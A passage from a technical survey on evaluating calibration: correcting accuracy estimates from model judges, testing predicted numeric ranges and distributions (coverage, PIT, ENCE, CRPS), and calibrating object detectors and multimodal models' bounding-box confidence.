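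Many pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. Judges also tended to endorse more wrong answers from models whose errors they shared. The correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52 on one set of questions and 0.44 and 0.46 on another. These correlations do not prove that shared errors cause the leniency, but giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote.

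Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking for several verdicts. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a majority of three verdicts accepts only about 10%. If it accepts the same wrong answers every time, the majority still accepts 20%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again, and other judges tend to accept it too.

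### Correcting an accuracy estimated by a model judge

The earlier correction for grading errors also applies when a language model grades a whole test:

a = (share accepted − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The same correction can estimate how many answers are right from an imperfect judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 1,000 answers. On a human-labelled sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, it accepted 90 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The corrected estimate of the answers' accuracy is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 71%.

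The correction here is small, but it raises the standard error from 1.4 percentage points to about 4, mostly because of the uncertainty from the 200 human labels. Having the judge grade a million answers would reduce the standard error only to about 3.5 points. An error in s affects the result in proportion to a, and an error in f in proportion to 1 − a, so when most answers are right, it is better to label more of the right ones. Lee and colleagues propose a method for dividing the labels between right and wrong answers to narrow the confidence interval.

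*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, which GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others. The confidence intervals came from resampling whole papers while also redrawing the two error rates. When similar pairs are rare, the corrected share depends heavily on the number of wrongly accepted pairs. If GPT-5.4 marked 5% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be 2%, but with five wrongly accepted pairs instead of three, it would fall just below zero.

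This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one error rate was estimated from three labels and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, because it divides by their difference.

A judge that misses most faults can make the fault rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer transactions that found only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. If such a judge caught a fifth of all individual faults and raised no false alarms, a reported fault rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. A reported rate of 0% can't be corrected this way, so the true rate remains unknown without human checks.

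Correcting each side of a comparison separately doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the difference either. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference between two conditions was 11.3 percentage points according to an automatic scorer and 7.0 according to the main reference rater, itself a language model. The correction lowered the automatic figure to 3.2 points, almost as far below 7.0 as the original was above it.

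An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human-labelled answers and uses the judge only to adjust for the rest:

accuracy = accuracy on the labelled answers + λ · (share accepted in the full test − share accepted among the labelled answers).

The tester chooses λ to reduce the variance. Suppose 70% of the labelled answers are right, the judge accepts 74% of the labelled answers and 76% of the full test, and λ is 0.8. The estimate is 0.70 + 0.8 × (0.76 − 0.74) = 0.716, or 71.6%. This formula doesn't divide by s − f, so a poor judge makes it less useful but not unstable. However, it requires labelled answers from the model under test.

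The older correction can reuse its error rates for a new model only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on that model's answers. In the earlier example of the related generator, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, or 74% of all answers. Correcting the 74% using the 20% rate of accepting wrong answers, measured on an unrelated generator, gives an estimated accuracy of 77%, but the true accuracy is 60%.

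## Testing predicted numbers and their error ranges

On a continuous scale, such as distance or temperature, the probability of predicting the true value exactly is zero, so "the probability of being correct" has no direct meaning. Instead, many models that predict numbers give a probability density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability that the true value lies in that range. The height of the curve is not a probability, because it can exceed 1 and depends on the unit of measurement. For example, a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres peaks at about 3.99 when distance is measured in metres and at about 0.04 when it is measured in centimetres.

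One solution is to set a tolerance. The curve above has 68% of its area within 0.1 metres of its centre, so the model has a confidence of 0.68 that its prediction is within 0.1 metres of the true value. The tester can then mark each prediction as a hit or a miss and use the same diagrams and metrics as for discrete answers. LifeEval did this with guesses about age at death. A tolerance works well when the task already has one, but the result applies only to that tolerance. The other solution is to have the model predict a range or a whole distribution, and test that.

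### Coverage at several levels

The predicted quantile at level p is the value that the true number should fall below with probability p. A 90% range usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, call a model calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(Y ≤ predicted quantile at level p) = p,

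where Y is now the true number. To draw the reliability diagram, the tester plots the share of true values below each quantile against its level. Kuleshov and colleagues summarise the plot by adding up the squared gaps at the chosen levels.

If the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many true values fall below the low quantiles and too few below the high ones, so the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. If the predictions are simply too high, the whole curve is above the diagonal. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) reports the first pattern for a model that forecasts time series, such as hourly electricity demand. The model's 80% ranges covered only 49.3% of the true values. Combining the distributions from several of its components raised coverage to 75.7%.

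A range can have the right coverage even when both of its ends are wrong. Suppose 5% of true values fall below the predicted 10% quantile and 85% fall below the predicted 90% quantile. The range between these quantiles covers 80% of true values, as it should, but both ends are too low. A shop that stocks up to the predicted 90% quantile of demand would run out 15% of the time instead of 10%. For this reason, *t₀* (2026), which introduces another time-series model, reports coverage for each quantile as well as for ranges.

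### The PIT histogram

A histogram can show the same errors. For each case, the tester calculates the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model assigned to values at or below the true one. If the true value is at the predicted 70% quantile, the PIT is 0.7. A calibrated model's PIT values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so each of ten equal-width bins should hold about 10% of them. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) describes this histogram as a practical check of calibration.

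| Shape of the histogram | What it usually means |
|---|---|
| Flat | Calibrated on average |
| High at both ends | Distributions too narrow |
| High in the middle | Distributions too wide |
| High on the left | Predictions too high |
| High on the right | Predictions too low |

The bar heights also vary by chance. With 200 independent cases and ten bars, a calibrated model would have about 20 cases in each bar, with a standard deviation of about 4.

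In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) used a version with four bars. They asked language models for distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with certain medical conditions. More than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted distributions, so the models tended to overestimate. For statistics about company funding, more than a quarter also fell in the highest quarter, which suggests that those distributions were too narrow as well.

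### Repairing the quantiles

Kuleshov and colleagues correct the quantile levels with isotonic regression, which can also recalibrate confidence scores. If only 80 of 100 true values fall below the predicted 95% quantile, the method relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. If 95 fall below the predicted 99% quantile, that becomes the new 95% quantile. On eight datasets, this lowered a neural network's average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.030. For a simpler linear model, it slightly increased the error on two of the eight.

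### Correct coverage with uninformative ranges

Suppose a model predicts the position of an object's edge in photographs, and its errors are normally distributed around zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 pixels in the easy half of the photographs and 10 pixels in the hard half. The table compares three ways to set 90% ranges.

| Range around the prediction | Easy cases covered | Hard cases covered | All cases covered | Average width |
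|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±12.8 pixels every time | Nearly 100% | 80% | 90% | 25.6 |
| ±3.3 if easy, ±16.4 if hard | 90% | 90% | 90% | 19.7 |
| ±10.4 or ±16.4, chosen at random | Nearly 100% | 80% | 90% | 26.8 |

The fixed range is like giving every discrete answer a confidence equal to the base rate. Such a forecast can be calibrated without being useful, so Kuleshov and colleagues also measure sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) set the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. The second set of ranges meets this goal better than the first.

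Coverage can also vary over time. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) notes that a method can have the right average coverage while alternating between ranges that are too narrow and too wide, so it measures coverage over moving windows of 100 time steps. Even if the errors are independent, chance alone gives the coverage of a 90% range a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in a window of that size.

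Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) raise a stronger objection to the quantile test in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. They show that a model can pass it even when its predicted uncertainty varies from case to case but is unrelated to the actual errors, as with the random ranges in the table. In one experiment, they gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10, while the real ones ranged from 0.1 to 1. After the isotonic repair, the coverage plot was almost exactly on the diagonal. Relabelling the quantile levels can always straighten the curve, because the share of true values below a quantile can only rise with its level.

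### Variance calibration

Levi and colleagues instead compare predictions that have the same stated uncertainty. If the model predicts a mean μ(X) and a standard deviation σ(X) for input X, they require that, for every value σ,

E[(μ(X) − Y)² | σ(X) = σ] = σ².

Among predictions with a stated standard deviation of 4 pixels, for example, the mean squared error should be 16. The tester sorts the cases by predicted standard deviation, divides them into equal-size groups and takes two figures from each. One is the square root of the average predicted variance (RMV), and the other is the square root of the mean squared error (RMSE). Plotting RMSE against RMV gives a reliability diagram, on which points above the diagonal show overconfidence. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) is the average over the groups of

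|RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

This test detects when a model's predicted uncertainties are random, but not when they are all the same. In the pixel example, the overall RMSE is √((4 + 100) / 2), or about 7.2, so a model that always predicts an uncertainty of 7.2 passes. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted uncertainties vary, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean.

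| Predicted standard deviation | ENCE | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 if easy, 10 if hard | 0% | 0.67 |
| 7.2 every time | 0% | 0 |
| 2 or 10, chosen at random | 144% | 0.67 |

Passing the variance test doesn't guarantee correct coverage. If the model that always predicts a standard deviation of 7.2 assumes normal errors, its 50% ranges cover 68% of the true values, because the errors from a mix of easy and hard cases aren't normally distributed. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff, 2022) shows that variance calibration implies quantile calibration if the predictions are unbiased and the errors are normal.

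Another weakness, according to *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), is that a model can compensate for its errors by reporting a larger variance. For example, predictions that are 3 pixels too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4 pixels around that average, pass if the model reports a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. A PIT histogram would reveal the bias.

To correct the uncertainty, Levi and colleagues multiply every predicted standard deviation by one factor, s, much as temperature scaling uses one parameter for confidence. For normal distributions, the best fit is

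s² = average of (error / predicted standard deviation)².

This can fix standard deviations that are all too small by the same proportion. It can't make random ones informative.

### Scoring the whole prediction

A proper scoring rule takes account of both calibration and sharpness. For a range with lower end l, upper end u and stated coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the true value to the range).

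The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so missing by one pixel raises the score as much as widening the range by 20 pixels. In the pixel example, the average score is 35.1 for the fixed ranges, 36.7 for the random ones and 24.8 for the informative ones, although all three have 90% coverage.

For a whole distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

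CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where F(z) is the predicted probability of a value of at most z, y is the true value, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For any one z, the squared term is the Brier score of the forecast that the true value will be at most z. The integral adds these up over every possible z. The result has the same unit as the prediction, and if the model predicts a single number with no uncertainty, it equals the absolute error. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, review the CRPS alongside nine other common metrics. For a normal distribution it has a simple formula. With t = (y − μ) / σ,

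CRPS = σ · [t · (2Φ(t) − 1) + 2φ(t) − 1/√π],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is its area to the left of t. When the prediction is exactly right, the CRPS is 0.5 pixels for a standard deviation of 2 and 2.3 for a standard deviation of 10. When it is wrong by 10 pixels, the narrower distribution scores 8.9 and the wider one 6.0.

If a model gives only a few quantiles, the tester can approximate the CRPS with a weighted sum of penalties for each quantile, as in *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026). Park and colleagues used the same lopsided penalties to train a verifier. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses seven quantiles to form a median and three ranges, then combines the median's absolute error with the three interval scores. Because the questions have different units, it ranks systems only by comparing them on the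 same question.

The CRPS responds weakly to overconfidence. If errors are normal and every predicted standard deviation is half the correct size, the 90% ranges cover only 59% of the true values, but the average CRPS rises by just 8%. If the standard deviations are 10% too small, it rises by 0.3%. When Wibbeke and colleagues shrank correct standard deviations by 10%, most proper scoring rules also changed little, by less than 3%, while metrics based on coverage nearly always detected the change. The researchers also recalibrated models on 16 real datasets with four methods, and in nearly every case at least one metric improved while another got worse.

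Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE as one of the two most dependable metrics in their tests. But a model that predicts the same standard deviation for every input can have an ENCE of zero, so it shouldn't be the only metric used. Coverage at several levels, a proper score and a comparison of errors between narrow and wide ranges each reveal faults that the others can miss.

### Several numbers at once

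A predicted box has four edges, and a 90% range for each edge does not give 90% coverage of the whole box. If the errors are independent, all four edges fall within their ranges with probability

0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%.

If the errors in a box's four coordinates are independent, each range needs 97.4% coverage for all four to hold 90% of the time. For normal errors, this means widening each range from ±1.64 to ±2.23 standard deviations. With 90% coverage per range, joint coverage can be as high as 90% if the four errors always rise and fall together, and is 60% in the worst case. Ranges with 97.5% coverage each give at least 90% joint coverage however the errors are related.

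Küppers and colleagues test the dimensions together using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the true values are from the prediction in units of predicted uncertainty and accounts for correlations between errors. When the errors are independent, its square is the sum of each squared error divided by its predicted variance. For four normal errors, 90% of these sums should be below 7.78. If every edge is off by 1.5 standard deviations, each is inside its own 90% range, but the sum is 9, so the box is outside the joint 90% region.

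Tests have found that detectors can both underestimate and overestimate their uncertainty about a box's position and size, which is separate from their confidence that an object is there. Levi and colleagues tested a detector on road scenes and found that its predicted standard deviations were too small. Multiplying them by 1.1 to 1.2 reduced the ENCE from 13–25% to 5–8%. The quantile repair they had criticised also reduced it, to 4–13%. Küppers and colleagues found that common detectors overestimated their spatial uncertainty. In one detector they examined, very large errors were also much more common than in a normal distribution, so a single standard deviation described the errors poorly.

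### How recent models perform

Models trained specifically to forecast time series can be well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five general-purpose ones and found them better calibrated than two baselines, and not systematically overconfident or underconfident. For the model in *t₀*, coverage was within 1.4 percentage points of the stated level at all eleven levels. But the basic *Morpheus-2.0* model gave ranges that were too narrow. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that conclusions can depend on the form of the forecast, how far ahead it looks and how testers average the results.

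Language models that state ranges in text have usually done worse. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models to estimate quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, to the nearest power of ten. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% ranges contained 63%, 59% and 64% of the answers. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the possibilities each time and neglects the extremes. A conformal adjustment, which used questions with known answers to widen the ranges, brought coverage close to the stated levels.

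*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that larger and newer models were also overconfident. It asked 11 models for 90% ranges for 1,000 quantities drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained the true value most often, 79.1% of the time, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, 61.5% of the time. All the models tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger, but some did this much more reliably than others. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

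Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Even perfectly calibrated models can show some of this difference, because the largest true values include many that were unexpectedly high. Grouping questions by predicted value would avoid this effect.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the best results for language models. Vivalt asked six models to predict the results of economics studies from the studies' published plans. The models' 80% ranges covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results for five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and 65.3% for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the models' uncertainty was informative. However, the models were tested on at most 36 papers, and several on fewer.

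Newer models only partly explain the difference between these two tests. GPT-5.1 fell about 15 percentage points short of the stated coverage in both. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 16 points short on the news questions, but its coverage of the economics results was statistically indistinguishable from 80%. The economics task may have been easier to calibrate, since most effects were small and Vivalt converted them to a common scale. Her prompt also told the models to allow for uncertainty about the effect and random variation in the study's sample.

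## Testing confidence in bounding boxes and screen clicks

A bounding box is a rectangle that marks where an object is in an image. An object detector gives each box four coordinates, a class such as "car" and usually a confidence score. Testers usually judge the position by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

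Suppose the true box is a square with sides of 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The prediction counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. If a detector made this error every time, its confidence would have to be 1 to be calibrated at the lower threshold and 0 at the higher one, so no single score could be calibrated at both.

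An error of a given size matters more on a small object. When a predicted box has the same size as the true one but lies d pixels to the side, and both are w pixels wide,

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

A shift of 4 pixels leaves an IoU of 0.92 on a 100-pixel object but only 0.43 on a 10-pixel one.

The threshold has a large effect on real detectors too. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, tested the widely used detector Faster R-CNN on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For the same boxes and scores, its calibration error rose from 0.192 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0.325 at 0.75.

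### Matching boxes to objects

An image may contain several objects, so the tester has to decide which one each box refers to. A common procedure goes through the boxes of one class from highest to lowest confidence. Each box is matched to the object of that class that has the highest IoU with it among those not yet matched, provided the IoU reaches the threshold, and counts as wrong if there is no such object.

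Each object can have only one match, so a second box on the same car counts as wrong even if it fits perfectly. Most detectors therefore delete any box whose IoU with a higher-scored box exceeds a set threshold. If the threshold is too high, duplicates remain and lower the share of correct boxes, which makes the scores look overconfident. If it is too low, the detector also deletes correct boxes around objects that are crowded together. A calibration result holds only for the threshold used in the test.

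Objects that the detector misses have no box and so no confidence score. Küppers and colleagues therefore compare confidence with precision, the share of boxes that are correct, and leave out recall, the share of objects that the detector finds. A detector that finds one of ten pedestrians, draws no other boxes, and gives its one box a confidence of 1 is perfectly calibrated by this standard.

Testers need another figure to show the missed objects. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, use the Localisation-Recall-Precision error (LRP). Each correct box adds a position error of (1 − IoU) / (1 − threshold), and

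LRP = (wrong boxes + missed objects + sum of position errors) / (wrong boxes + missed objects + correct boxes).

A detector draws eight correct boxes, each with an IoU of 0.8, and two wrong ones, and it misses two objects. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, each correct box has a position error of (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The LRP is (2 + 2 + 8 × 0.4) / 12 = 0.6, and lower is better.

### Which boxes to count

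Detectors tend to produce many more boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores. On COCO, testers usually keep up to 100 boxes per image. Oksuz and colleagues found that the detector ATSS produced an average of 86.4 boxes per image for images that contained an average of 7.3 objects.

A wrong box with a score near 0 is almost perfectly calibrated, so including many such boxes hides the calibration errors in the rest. Suppose an image has six boxes whose scores are all 0.2 too high. Adding 94 wrong boxes with a score of 0 reduces the calibration error from 0.2 to 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012. When Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes, the measured calibration error fell, although the detector had not improved.

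Testers can avoid this by dropping boxes below a cut-off, but using the same cut-off for every detector favours some of them. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared the calibration of five detectors at different cut-offs, and one detector ranked last at 0.30 but first at 0.70. The cut-off with the lowest LRP was about 0.30 for ATSS and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, and at those cut-offs each detector kept about six boxes per image. It is fairest to test each detector at the cut-off it will have in use, selected on separate data.

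### What the ideal confidence is

Detection ECE (D-ECE) is the ordinary ECE with precision in place of accuracy. With N boxes in total and n_j in group j,

D-ECE = Σ (n_j / N) · |confidence_j − precision_j|.

The ideal confidence is the probability that the box has the right class and reaches the IoU threshold.

Küppers and colleagues also group boxes by position and size, because errors can differ across an image. One detector's calibration error rose towards the edges, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. For another detector, SSD, the error was 0.114 when they grouped boxes by confidence, width and height. Recalibrating with confidence alone reduced this to only 0.107, but also using width and height reduced it to 0.047. Grouping by several properties at once requires a lot of data, because eight ranges for each of these three properties make 512 groups. Some of the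 remaining error is due to chance.

D-ECE ignores how well a correct box fits, so Oksuz and colleagues proposed localisation-aware ECE (LaECE). For each class,

LaECE = Σ (n_j / N) · |confidence_j − precision_j × IoU_j|,

where IoU_j is the average IoU of the correct boxes in group j. The final figure is the average over the classes. Suppose 100 boxes have a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are correct with an average IoU of 0.85. D-ECE is 0. The ideal confidence under LaECE is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, so LaECE is 0.12.

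An ideal LaECE score of 0.68 could mean that every box is correct with an IoU of 0.68, or that 68% of the boxes fit perfectly and the rest contain no object, so it isn't a probability. Software that decides when a car should brake has to distinguish these cases, which requires the probability that D-ECE tests. The LaECE score is more useful for choosing the best-fitting of several boxes.

Kuzucu and colleagues go further and lower the IoU threshold to 0, so that the ideal confidence is simply the expected IoU. They call this version LaECE₀. They give the example of two cars whose predicted boxes have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. If a detector knew these values, its ideal scores at a threshold of 0.5 for the other two measures would be:

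| Measure | Box with IoU 0.74 | Box with IoU 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| D-ECE | 1 | 0 |
| LaECE | 0.74 | 0 |
| LaECE₀ | 0.74 | 0.48 |

They also report the average absolute difference between confidence and IoU. This measure can reward overconfidence when the detector is uncertain. If a box has a 60% chance of an IoU of 0.9 and a 40% chance of an IoU of 0, a confidence of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.36, while a confidence equal to the expected IoU, 0.54, has an expected error of 0.43.

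Kuzucu and colleagues point out that averaging D-ECE over several IoU thresholds doesn't solve the problem of choosing a threshold. If the earlier box with an IoU of 0.67 has a confidence of c, its error is 1 − c at a threshold of 0.5 and c at 0.75. The average is 0.5 whatever the value of c, so no confidence score does better than another on this measure.

### Simple recalibration compared with special training

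Several research groups have trained detectors with an extra penalty for miscalibration and reported that this worked better than recalibrating afterwards. Kuzucu and colleagues found that these comparisons had put recalibration at a disadvantage, because researchers had used a fixed cut-off of 0.30 and fitted the recalibration map on a different dataset from the one they tested on. Isotonic regression fitted on another set of photographs raised the D-ECE of the detector Deformable DETR on COCO from 0.128 to 0.142, whereas fitting it on separate COCO images reduced the error to 0.013.

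The ordinary detectors in these comparisons were also undertrained. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the ordinary Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 0.138, compared with 0.084 for Cal-DETR, a version trained for calibration. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for four times as long and on larger images, Deformable DETR had the lower error, at 0.029 compared with 0.040 for Cal-DETR.

The table shows their results on COCO, with an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a cut-off of 0.30.

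| Version of Deformable DETR | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correction | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| Cal-DETR | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| Platt scaling fitted for D-ECE | 0.009 | 0.163 |
| Isotonic regression fitted for D-ECE | 0.013 | 0.157 |
| Isotonic regression fitted for LaECE | 0.102 | 0.089 |

Recalibration beat Cal-DETR by a wide margin on the measure used to fit the recalibration. Fitting for D-ECE made LaECE worse, as expected, because the ideal confidence scores differ between the two measures. A developer therefore has to decide what the confidence score should mean before correcting it.

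Isotonic regression also worked on other detectors. Across 14 of them, it reduced LaECE₀ from a range of 0.106–0.344 to a range of 0.067–0.089. The benefit is less certain on unfamiliar images. For Deformable DETR, the correction reduced LaECE₀ from 0.185 to 0.100 on street scenes with added fog, but raised it from 0.164 to 0.172 on everyday photographs from another source.

### Tiny objects

IoU can be too strict for very small objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies infrared images from drones, in which a typical person is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. A box shifted two pixels sideways and one vertically has an IoU of 0.87 for an object of 32 × 96 pixels but only 0.30 for one of 4 × 12.

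Because of this strictness, calibration training can make calibration worse. Zhang and Su trained a detector with a loss that penalized the gap between its confidence in each box and whether the box was correct by IoU. On the images where people stood out least from the background, LaECE rose from 0.069 to 0.076. They argue that the training lowered the detector's confidence in boxes that were visibly on the person.

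They replaced IoU with a measure based on distance, the normalized Wasserstein distance. Despite its name, higher values mean a better fit. For boxes of equal size it is

exp(−distance between centres / 15.6 pixels),

where 15.6 reflects the typical size of a person in the training images. The same small shift then gives 0.87 for both objects. Training with this measure gave a lower calibration error than training with IoU, at almost the same detection accuracy, when they judged both by the new measure.

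But the new measure can be too lenient. If a value above 0.5 counts as correct, a box of the right size can be almost 11 pixels off and still pass, which is enough to miss a person 4 pixels wide completely. Zhang and Su found that, when no other person was nearby, 83.8% of the boxes that failed the IoU test passed the new one. Their median distance from the true centre was 4.5 pixels, so many were probably good enough to lead a rescuer to the right place. A limit in metres on the ground would fit that purpose better than either measure.

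### Detectors that take a text description

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever object a user describes in words and score each region of the image by how well it matches the text. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, found that this score also depends on the object's size and the wording of the request. For the detector GroundingDINO, the average score was 0.18 for small objects and 0.52 for large ones. When they changed only the request, from a specific one such as "a dog" to "an object", the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.19.

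Small objects may be harder to find, so a detector can give them lower scores and still be well calibrated, as long as the scores match its precision. Soon and Hsieh report that scores were too low for objects of all sizes, with an average gap between score and precision of 0.384 for small objects and 0.205 for large ones. But the ECE was 0.102 for small objects and 0.110 for large ones, so by that measure small objects were no worse calibrated. An average gap can't exceed the ECE if every box has equal weight in both, so the reported gaps probably give equal weight to each range of scores, including ranges with few boxes.

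Size still affects where to put the cut-off. To find half of the objects, the detector needed a cut-off of 0.129 for small ones and 0.476 for large ones. Soon and Hsieh raised the scores of small objects with the formula

new score = score^(1/1.28),

which turns 0.18 into 0.26. They estimated the exponent from the spread of the scores, without any labels. The ECE for small objects fell to 0.047, and more of them appeared among the ten highest-scored boxes in an image. More wrong boxes also moved up the ranking.

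### A margin around the box

A confidence score does not show how far the edges of a box may be from the object's true edges. Conformal prediction can add a margin to the box so that it contains the whole object with a chosen probability. To aim for 90%, the tester takes 99 labelled objects that the detector found and measures how far each predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box. The 90th-smallest distance is the margin for new boxes.

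Each distance covers all four sides at once, which avoids the problem that four separate 90% ranges rarely give 90% coverage of the whole box. Conformal prediction needs exchangeable data, and several objects from one photograph are not independent, so the tester should use one object per photograph.

A margin in pixels suits some objects better than others. Adding 12 pixels to each side of a 100-pixel square box widens it to 124 pixels, but adding the same margin to a 10-pixel square box widens it to 34 pixels and makes its area more than 11 times as large. Measuring the distances relative to the size of the predicted box usually gives more useful margins.

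The margin can't help with objects that the detector misses. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and the margin covers 90% of those, only 72% of all pedestrians are inside an expanded box.

### Boxes that a multimodal model writes as text

General multimodal models can also locate objects by writing the coordinates of a box as text, but by default they don't give a confidence score for each box. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to obtain these scores on 20 sets of images, including aerial photographs, X-rays and sports scenes.

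Gare and colleagues measured success by average precision. To calculate it, the tester sorts the boxes by score, lowers the cut-off step by step and averages the precision over all levels of recall. The result is then averaged over classes and IoU thresholds and reported on a scale from 0 to 100. Qwen3-VL-30B reached 11.9 when every box had a score of 1, and 19.4 when it stated a confidence for each box. However, the researchers had also improved the description of each object in the prompt, so only part of that gain came from the scores.

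Their comparison of scores under the improved prompt is clearer. In one method, they drew each predicted box on the image, asked the model whether the object was inside, and calculated

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The yes-or-no check is the same idea as P(True) for text answers, and it raised average precision from 19.4 to 21.6. A score from a separate model that compared the image inside the box with the class name lowered it to 16.4. The yes-or-no check needs an extra call for every box, and it requires token probabilities. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't provide those, so Gare and colleagues had Qwen3-VL check Gemini's boxes, which makes the result a verifier score.

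A rise in average precision shows that the scores rank boxes better. It isn't evidence of calibration, because average precision, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Gare and colleagues describe the yes-or-no check as calibrating the model's confidence, but testing that would require comparing the scores with the share of boxes that are correct. The check also increased the number of missed objects, possibly because some correct boxes got low scores. This matters if a system drops boxes below a cut-off.

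#### Coordinate token probabilities

The probabilities of the coordinate tokens take almost no extra work to collect, but they reveal little about whether a box is right. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection...*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,200 descriptions of objects in photographs. The average probability of the coordinate tokens had an AUROC of only 0.612 to 0.665 for telling right boxes from wrong ones. The researchers cite a benchmark of 27 uncertainty scores for screen clicks to support the same point.

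One likely reason is that some digits of a number matter more than others. When a model splits its probability between 419 and 420, the token probability is low, although either value would do. A split between 219 and 719 may reflect uncertainty about which of two objects is the right one. Cui and colleagues note that giving more weight to the leading digits helps.

Asking the model again with a slightly different view of the image can also reveal uncertainty, but it misses errors that the model repeats. In four models, 21% to 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in much the same place under all seven altered views.

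Cui and colleagues focused mainly on boxes on the wrong object, with an IoU below 0.1, which made up 28% to 48% of each model's errors. A robot can often still grasp a cup if the box around it is loose, but not if the box is around the plate instead. They fitted a linear map that predicts the box from the model's activations just before it writes the coordinates. If the predicted box differs from the written one, the model may have picked the wrong object.

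When the most suspicious fifth of the boxes went to review, adding this signal to a probe that needed no labels raised the share of wrong-object errors caught from 50.5% to 60.7%, compared with 30.9% for coordinate token probabilities. The signal raised the share of all errors caught only from 51.8% to 52.4%, so it is worth adding when a box on the wrong object is a worse error than a loose one.

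#### Answers and boxes from the same model

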